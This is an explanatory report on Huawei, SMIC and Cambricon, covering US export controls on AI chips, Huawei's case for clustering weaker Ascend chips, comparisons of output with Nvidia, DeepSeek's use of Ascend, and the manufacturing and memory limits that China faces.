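# What the leaders of Huawei, SMIC and Cambricon say about AI chips, export controls and AI's risks

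## The three companies and the restrictions they work under

Huawei, SMIC and Cambricon are Chinese companies that design or manufacture AI chips, which are used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American company Nvidia leads the world market for these chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted which of them China can buy. These restrictions have made the output of Chinese suppliers a matter of national policy in both countries. The United States also restricts trade with all three companies. In interviews, results calls and talks to staff, their leaders have discussed how far China can supply its own computing power, how US export controls have affected their companies, and what dangers AI may bring.

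### What each company does and who speaks for it

Producing an AI chip usually takes several kinds of firm. A designer draws up the circuits and sends the design files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Packaging plants then cut up the wafers and join each processor to its memory, and a system builder links the finished chips so that many can work on one task.

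Huawei, based in Shenzhen, designs chips and builds systems. It is best known for telecoms equipment and phones, and is by far the largest of the three companies. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, of which it spent 192.3 billion on research and development. Its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Huawei links these chips into clusters and calls the largest tightly linked ones SuperPoDs. The business daily 21世纪经济报道 reported in *华为高层内部万字长文曝光* (2026) that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in 2026 that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia, by which he meant a supplier of machines on which other firms build their models. He admitted that Huawei had started early on its own large models but had not come to dominate.

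Ren Zhengfei is Huawei's founder and chief executive, according to a September 2026 report in 21世纪经济报道. *华为管理层更新* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, also lists him as an ordinary director, based on Huawei's website on 23 October. Liang Hua is chairman, but the deputy chairmen take six-month turns as "rotating chairman" and head the board and its executive committee while they hold the post, as Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* explains. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun in Chinese) is the current rotating chairman, and Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman* gives his term as 1 October 2026 to the end of March 2027. Guo Ping, a former rotating chairman who joined Huawei in 1988, now chairs the supervisory board, as the Beijing reporter 张 (2026) confirmed in September in *近万字座谈纪要，华为监事会主席郭平谈大模型、半导体等业务布局*. A supervisory board in a Chinese company oversees the directors and does not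 run the business, so Guo speaks as a senior insider who does not set production targets.

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers. In October 2017 it made Liang Mong-song co-chief executive alongside Zhao Haijun. Most of what SMIC has said publicly about demand and capacity comes from Zhao, who answers analysts' questions on the quarterly results calls. Liang, an engineer who had worked at the foundries of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, seldom speaks in public.

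Cambricon designs AI chips but depends on outside manufacturers to make all the chips it sells. Chen Tianshi founded it in 2016 with his older brother, Chen Yunji. Both had been researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and Chen Yunji is still a professor at its Institute of Computing Technology. The Wire China's company profile *Cambricon Technologies Corporation Limited*, which has figures from September 2025, lists Chen Tianshi as chief executive and chairman. He owned 29.2% of the shares at that time, and the institute owned 15.7%.

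### The technical terms

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name, such as 7 nm (nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre), once gave the size of a feature on the chip but is now only a label. Chips made on later nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less electricity per operation, so a designer with access to a later node can build an AI chip that does more arithmetic for the same size and power.

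Foundries print circuits with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the lines can be. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. A foundry with only DUV can still reach 7 nm by printing the same layer in several passes, but each pass adds time and another chance of error. AI chips pack in as many transistors as possible, so without EUV they cost more to make and later nodes are harder to reach.

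Some chips on every wafer fail, and the yield is the share that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, a yield of 80% gives 48 to sell and a yield of 30% gives 18. AI chips tend to have lower yields than phone chips because they are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to have a flaw.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory stacked in layers right beside the processor. To produce each word of an answer, an AI chip has to fetch many of the model's numbers from memory. If they arrive slowly, even a fast processor has to wait. A country with plenty of good processors can therefore still be short of useful AI chips if it doesn't have enough HBM.

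Makers usually state an AI chip's speed in PFLOPS, a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The speed depends on the number format, because a chip can process shorter numbers faster. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does about 1 PFLOPS in FP16 and about 2 in FP8. Companies can choose which format to advertise, so two chips' speeds are comparable only if both figures use the same one.

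Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. This lets them compare a year's output of Ascend chips with a year's output of Nvidia chips. The measure usually leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100-equivalent figure can perform quite differently on real work.

### The US restrictions, 2019 to 2026

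The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls on technology. Its Entity List names organisations that the government thinks are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled items. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, which helps to explain why companies tend to stay on the list.

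The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, from 16 May 2019. The stated reason was that US prosecutors had charged Huawei with supplying American goods and financial services to Iran in breach of sanctions, which was unrelated to AI. Suppliers now needed a licence to provide Huawei with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS would presume that applications should be denied. In 2020 BIS extended the requirement to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment. TSMC, which had manufactured HiSilicon's most advanced designs, stopped supplying Huawei that September, leaving it able to design leading chips but without the foundry that could make them.

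SMIC's listing followed on 18 December 2020, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry serves the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military suppliers. The listing was narrower than Huawei's. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm or below, including EUV technology, and officials would judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" mattered a good deal because many of the machines a foundry uses at 7 nm are also used for older nodes.

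On 7 October 2022 the United States moved from controlling named companies to controlling kinds of goods and their uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for sending advanced AI chips to China. The rules also required licences for equipment going to any factory in China that makes processors with non-flat transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, or memory beyond certain thresholds. BIS would presume denial of these licences for Chinese-owned factories. The 16/14 nm limit was stricter for SMIC than the 10 nm limit in its own listing. Americans, including the engineers who install and service the machines, could no longer support such factories without a licence. The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work on 12 October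 and the chip controls on 21 October.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Cambricon to its Entity List on 16 December 2022. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), it accused Cambricon, its subsidiaries and several other organisations of acquiring or trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". The same list included the Institute of Computing Technology, where the Chen brothers' work began. BIS also attached a "foreign direct product" rule to these entries, which applies US law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines would therefore need a US licence to make Cambricon any chips the rule covers, as it would for Huawei.

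The main new target of the US export controls announced on 2 December 2024 was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) set out controls on both American and foreign HBM, explaining that it is critical to training and running AI at scale. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron made nearly all HBM at the time. The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking machine, as well as software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips, which a foundry without EUV needs. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List the same day.

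The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, warned buyers of Chinese chips that an existing rule applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The rule forbids anyone to use or trade in an item knowing that it was exported in breach of US controls. BIS reasoned that a Chinese AI chip above the control threshold was probably designed with American software, made with machines derived from American technology, or both. Sending the design files to the foundry might then require one licence, and sending the finished chips back another. If those licences were missing, a company that used the chips, in the United States or abroad, risked fines or imprisonment for its staff. BIS named only Ascend models, but its reasoning extends to any chip of that class from a Chinese designer, including Cambricon. BIS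 relied on a presumption about how such chips are made and gave no evidence of how Huawei had made these three.

Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the latest measure as a way to close that route. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions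 of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one are counted together. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule puts no new limit on how many chips Huawei or Cambricon can sell at home. If anything, it should bring them customers, since a Chinese developer who can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy Ascend. But Morrison Foerster also say the rule works against Chinese designers in one way. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer lacks US approval.

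### Three meanings of self-sufficiency

When Chinese executives talk about China supplying its own AI chips, they may mean designing the chips, manufacturing them, or manufacturing enough of them.

The claim that these chips are Chinese is easiest to accept for their design, since Huawei and Cambricon both employ engineers who design complete AI chips. The one doubt is about the software they use to do it, because BIS presumes that Chinese designers probably still rely on American programs.

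China needs a domestic foundry that can manufacture those designs at a node advanced enough to be useful, and SMIC is the main candidate. But a factory in China may still depend on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, which the controls of 2022 and 2024 target. A factory that already has these machines can keep producing for some time, but it will find it hard to expand or to replace them.

Chip output depends on how many wafers the foundries can process, what share of the chips work and how much HBM the packaging plants can get, and the tightest of these limits sets the total. Whether that total is enough depends on demand, which rises whenever the United States cuts off another supply of Nvidia chips. A company can demonstrate an excellent processor and still be unable to deliver a tenth of the orders.

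Guo acknowledged to new employees in 2026 that Huawei is constrained at advanced nodes and so has to bind chip design and manufacturing more closely together to compensate, in 张's account. He added that the architecture of the Ascend 950 series narrows the gap with rivals and may allow Huawei to catch up. 21世纪经济报道 reported that he was also confident Huawei can offer China and the world a solid choice in AI computing, which it can do only if it can build the chips in very large numbers. Ren also conceded a manufacturing handicap in 2025 when he argued that many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones, an approach that requires even more chips.

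## Ren Zhengfei's claim that many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones

Ren made this argument in an interview that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, put on its front page on 10 June 2025. Asked what the US warning about Ascend chips meant for Huawei, he replied that the Americans had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that "our single chips are still one generation behind the US", as translated by Schneider (2025) in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. Ren said Huawei compensates by using mathematics to make up for physics, "non-Moore" methods to make up for Moore's law, and clusters to make up for single chips. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Huawei cannot keep up with it because its foundry lacks the machines to print much smaller transistors, so it tries to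 gain speed through algorithms, packaging and networks.

Ren was bolder later in the interview, saying there was no need to worry about chips because "with stacking and clustering, our computing outcomes match the state of the art". Schneider added a note asking how this was consistent with the earlier admission. The two remarks are compatible because the admission is about a single chip and the later claim is about a system of many. A hundred slow chips can do more arithmetic than ten fast ones. Ren also made a weaker claim, that clusters are good enough for practical applications and meet Huawei's current needs. That could be true even if Chinese systems remained far behind the best ones abroad.

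The admission was about right in June 2025, though it may have slightly understated Huawei's lag. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) listed the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, at about 0.75 PFLOPS in FP16. Nvidia's H100 does 0.99, and the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed it, does 2.25. The gap has since grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the newer Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, about half the speed of an H100, and concludes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. Huawei gave the 950 smaller processors than the 910C, probably because small ones are easier to make. If by "stacking" Ren meant layering processor circuits on top of each other, Huawei does not plan to do that in Ascend chips until 2030, so his claim depends mostly on clustering.

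### How clustering works

A large AI model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least six chips to hold the model. Companies use many more to serve more users at once or to train faster.

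A model processes its input in dozens of layers, one after another. Engineers can give each chip a few layers, and each chip then passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. They can also split a single layer, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication. Splitting layers gives faster answers, but the chips have to exchange their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. A chip that finishes early sits idle until the last result arrives.

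Suppose one step of the work takes a single chip 100 milliseconds. Ten chips can share the arithmetic and finish it in 10 milliseconds, but if exchanging data takes another 5, the step takes 15 and the chips idle for a third of the time. With a hundred chips, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond and the exchange still takes 5, so the hundred chips are only about 17 times as fast as one.

Weaker chips make this worse, because it takes more of them to do the same arithmetic. Ren's approach therefore depends on a very good network. Software can hide part of the delay by giving the chips two batches of requests, so they work on one while the results of the other travel across the network.

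### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei already had such a system when Ren spoke. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes the system's network as "non-blocking", meaning that every chip can send data at its full rate at the same time. Each server holds eight chips. Data moves less than 3% more slowly between servers than within one, and the extra delay is under a millionth of a second.

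Ren's claim holds when whole systems are compared. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but CloudMatrix has five times as many chips. Together they reach 300 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format, almost twice as much as Nvidia's rack. CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times as much memory and can read it 2.1 times as fast.

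The main drawback is electricity use. CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack, or about 2.5 times as much for the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues argued that China has enough power for this, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid, but lacks chips. Comparing CloudMatrix with a single Nvidia rack also favors Huawei, because a customer could buy two. Two Nvidia racks would beat CloudMatrix on 16-bit arithmetic and use about half the electricity, although chips in different racks exchange data more slowly. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system, then dropped it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and any of them can fail.

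Zuo and colleagues tested how well CloudMatrix runs DeepSeek-R1. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds for the next token. Relative to the chip's arithmetic speed, this was better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. So the network was keeping Huawei's weaker chips busy, which Ren's argument requires. But those Nvidia chips were from the company's previous generation, and the team didn't test the machines side by side. When the team cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip.

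The paper also gives a good example of mathematics making up for physics. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, which DeepSeek uses on Nvidia chips. The engineers converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers, which the 910C can process, and got about the same accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is more than twenty times larger, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network at this size, so the company has arranged the chips in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks make a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip has to make several hops over shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei says each chip can put about 1 terabyte a second into the network and receive data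 at the same rate, but data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how much slower communication is between distant chips.

This is less of a problem for some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers consist of small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in such a layer and uses eight for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run, which suits a weak chip. Zuo and colleagues placed one expert on each of a 910C's two processors, while DeepSeek placed three on each H800. Spreading the experts out means sending more messages, but they are tiny, with 96% only two bytes long according to Huawei. The number of messages a chip can handle each second then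 matters more than the capacity of its links. The software still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

It is unclear whether anyone is using a complete Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Li (2026), in *China AI compute race enters supernode era*, reported in July that the system would debut at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it was displayed that month. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report from 17 September, described it as launched "only months ago" and covered the unveiling of its successor, the Atlas 960. Epoch AI gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for the Atlas 950. Ascend 950 chips are certainly in use, but by early December no customer appeared to have confirmed running the full 8,192 as one system.

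On paper the SuperPoD is enormous. Epoch AI gives the Ascend 950 a peak speed of 2 PFLOPS in FP4, so a full system has

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 PFLOPS.

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has a peak of 13.5 PFLOPS in the same format, and

16,384 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 1,214.

About 1,214 B300s, which would fill 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, can therefore do the same arithmetic. Each one replaces nearly seven Ascends.

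This sum leaves out several things, some of which favour Huawei. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with the faster memory, reads 4 terabytes a second and a B300 reads 8. A SuperPoD full of 950DTs could read its memory more than three times as fast as the 1,214 B300s, which is an advantage when a model is generating text. Nvidia's network also slows data to a ninth of its speed when it leaves a rack. But the Ascends would cost far more. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives about $164 million for the Ascends and $49 million for the B300s.

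The sum also assumes that all the chips reach their peak speed and never idle. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They explained that only a fraction of the chips meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts the weaker ones into lesser versions. Some chips may therefore fall short of 2 PFLOPS.

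### Huawei's total output against Nvidia's

A country's total supply of chips also matters, and clustering doesn't increase it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the 2025 figure at 805,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and they are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

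About 1.07 million of the Ascends in this estimate are 950s, enough for roughly 130 full SuperPoDs if Huawei used them for nothing else. Even if Huawei joined its whole year's output into one cluster in which no chip ever idled, the cluster would have about a twenty-sixth of the computing power Nvidia produces in the same year. Better networking cannot close a gap of this size. Huawei would have to make many more chips, but it is short of both memory and manufacturing capacity.

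The 4% does not compare China with the United States, because Nvidia sells to many countries and China also has chips from Nvidia and other Chinese designers. One way to compare the two countries is to look at their large data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can use, and Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips are inside.

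Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The report projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

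Cottier and Bye also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At their conversion rate of 0.76 H100s per chip, these would together equal about 690,000 H100s, around 60% of Colossus 2. China could in principle have built a world-class cluster by putting most of its best domestic chips in one place, but its other AI companies would have had to do without them.

### Software and DeepSeek's use of Ascend

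Ren told the *People's Daily* that nobody can choke off China's software, because it consists of mathematics and code. Export controls on machines and memory do not stop Huawei from writing programs, but good software takes years of use and correction. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is about twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which translates developers' programs into instructions for Ascend chips. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to help customers such as Baidu and Tencent move their programs to it. Many Chinese teams ran finished models on Ascend and kept their Nvidia chips for training.

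Training a model on a cluster is harder than running a finished one, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks and a fault in one can stop the rest. A company that only runs a finished model can divide its users among separate groups of chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

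The two companies have worked together more successfully since then. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel, who ran their own tests on an Ascend 950, now call Huawei's software "mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different users in mind, since DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at low-level chip programming and can work around problems that would stop an ordinary customer.

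On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that these chips already handle substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, the average request was about 98,000 tokens long. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

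Caching accounts for much of the short wait. Many requests begin with text that the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and it can reuse the stored results. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), 97.2% of the input was cached, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip took in 929,600 tokens a second including cached text, and 26,030 excluding it.

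A market summary, 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), compares the Ascend 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. With few users, the Ascend generated text at 94% of the rival's speed. At full load, its throughput was only 33% of the rival's for reading prompts and 42% for writing answers, so replacing one rival chip would take roughly two to three Ascends. The summary is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a busy chip has to do more arithmetic, which is the Ascend's weak point.

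DeepSeek's figures are good evidence for Ren's weaker claim, that Huawei's systems are fit for practical use, but they don't show whether DeepSeek could now train a leading model on Ascend. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, training on domestic chips is possible at a scale that DeepSeek reportedly could not manage with R2.

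### Ren's forecast of a computing surplus

Ren went further on 14 November 2025, when he met contestants from an international programming competition. Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reported from the transcript that he expected the world to have too much computing power and thought practical uses of AI mattered more than theoretical breakthroughs.

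A year later there was no sign of a surplus in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas, but a company with chips to spare would have little reason to delay exporting them. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the export controls and predicts that China's shortage will get worse as demand for AI grows.

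Ren may prove right in the long run, for instance if models become much cheaper to run or if China's factories expand faster than demand. But Shan and Patel wrote in October 2026 that DeepSeek, the customer that has done most to make Ascend chips useful, could not buy the computing power it needed.

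## Making the chips: SMIC's limits and Cambricon's dependence on them

The shortage DeepSeek ran into starts in manufacturing. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to make advanced processors by a slow and wasteful method, and Chinese memory makers produce little HBM. Both problems also affect Cambricon, which uses the same foundry as Huawei and competes with it for memory.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

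The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ depends on the foundry's skill but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives

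0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

Lines can therefore repeat every 72 nm at best and about every 80 nm in practice, but the finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip repeat roughly every 40 nm.

Foundries get round this limit with multipatterning. In the simplest version, engineers divide the pattern for one layer between two masks, the stencils through which the light passes. The foundry prints every other line with the first mask, etches these lines into the wafer, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps with the second. Another version needs only one exposure to form the lines. The foundry coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then dissolves the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process turns those two walls into four. The foundry then uses more exposures to cut the lines to length.

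A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as long on the printing machine, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires may touch. Every round of coating, etching and cleaning can leave a stray particle. If each extra step spoiled 0.5% of the chips, 40 extra steps would spoil 18% of them.

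This makes advanced chips expensive to produce, but not impossible. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China can still import, can produce 7 nm-class chips. It could probably produce more advanced ones if a chipmaker were willing to pay for slow production and low yields.

SMIC calls its successive advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's densest process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips reaches 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3, but TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

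### Yield and the smaller dies of the Ascend 950

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a circuit, and large AI chips often contain two. Suppose that flaws fall at random across a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has AD flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = e^(−AD).

SMIC does not publish its defect density, so take 0.3 flaws per cm² as an assumption. The Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Their yields would be

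- 665 mm²: e^(−6.65 × 0.3) ≈ 14%
- 400 mm²: e^(−4.00 × 0.3) ≈ 30%

A wafer produces more working chips with the smaller die, because more dies fit on it and a larger share of them work. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which 11 would work, enough for five 910Cs. It has room for about 143 of the smaller dies, of which 43 would work, enough for 21 Ascend 950s.

Huawei had more reason to worry about yield with the 950 than with the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which Huawei had used through an intermediary in breach of US controls. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

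The assumed 0.3 flaws per cm² is close to the figure in an Epoch AI example. If a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%, the defect density is about 0.26, and an 800 mm² die on the same process would yield 12%. The real density could be higher or lower. At 0.15, the two Ascend dies would yield 37% and 55%, and shrinking them would matter less. The formula is also somewhat pessimistic, because real flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because Huawei can still sell some flawed chips as lesser versions.

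### Whether N+3 can make AI chips

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's newest process, N+3, suits AI chips. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, March 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed SMIC can make production-quality phone chips on N+3. But TechInsights believes the process will not be viable for data-centre chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will mean low yields on their much larger dies. It adds that China might carry on anyway out of national pride. Epoch AI says the Ascend 950, Huawei's AI chip, uses N+3, and expects Huawei to make more than a million of them this year.

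Both may be right about yield and still disagree about whether the chips are worth making. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million working dies, which at 43 per wafer takes about 50,000 wafers a year, or 4,200 a month. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, so these chips would use about 7% of that capacity. If only a tenth of the dies worked, the chips would use about 21%. Packaging losses would raise these shares, and N+3 lines presumably account for only part of the 60,000 wafers, but a poor yield alone would not stop Huawei from making a million chips.

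A yield of 10 or 20% would make the chips expensive. A designer competing with TSMC's customers on price could hardly accept that, and TechInsights' scepticism makes sense by that standard. But Huawei sells mainly to Chinese companies that cannot freely buy the better chips. DeepSeek's heavy use of the Ascend 950 since then suggests that Huawei is getting working chips in quantity, whatever they cost to make.

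### Stacking logic

Huawei calls its plan to stack layers of transistors LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two dies and join them through dense rows of copper contacts, a technique known as hybrid bonding. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many can fit in the same area. Some signals also travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across, which saves time and power.

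Huawei is trying this on phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin, which is partly folded into two layers, has 54% more transistors per unit area than the previous Kirin, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. According to Epoch AI, the first folded Ascend is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before cutting them up, it cannot choose which dies to pair, and each folded chip works only if both its dies do. A 30% yield becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, before any bonding failures. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids this, but requires a different kind of machine. Heat is another difficulty, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. China can build on the experience of the memory maker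 YMTC, which already uses hybrid bonding, and most of the machines needed for hybrid bonding are outside US controls.

Stacking layers of logic may help Huawei get past SMIC's limits, but Nvidia is expected to do it in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an Ascend, and with much denser layers.

### The memory shortage

Memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC does at present. Epoch AI built up its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

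| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 50% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 29% |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 16% |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 5% |

Only about one in six Ascend chips has Chinese-made HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

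The stockpile dates from late 2024. SemiAnalysis found that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement. China had about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year.

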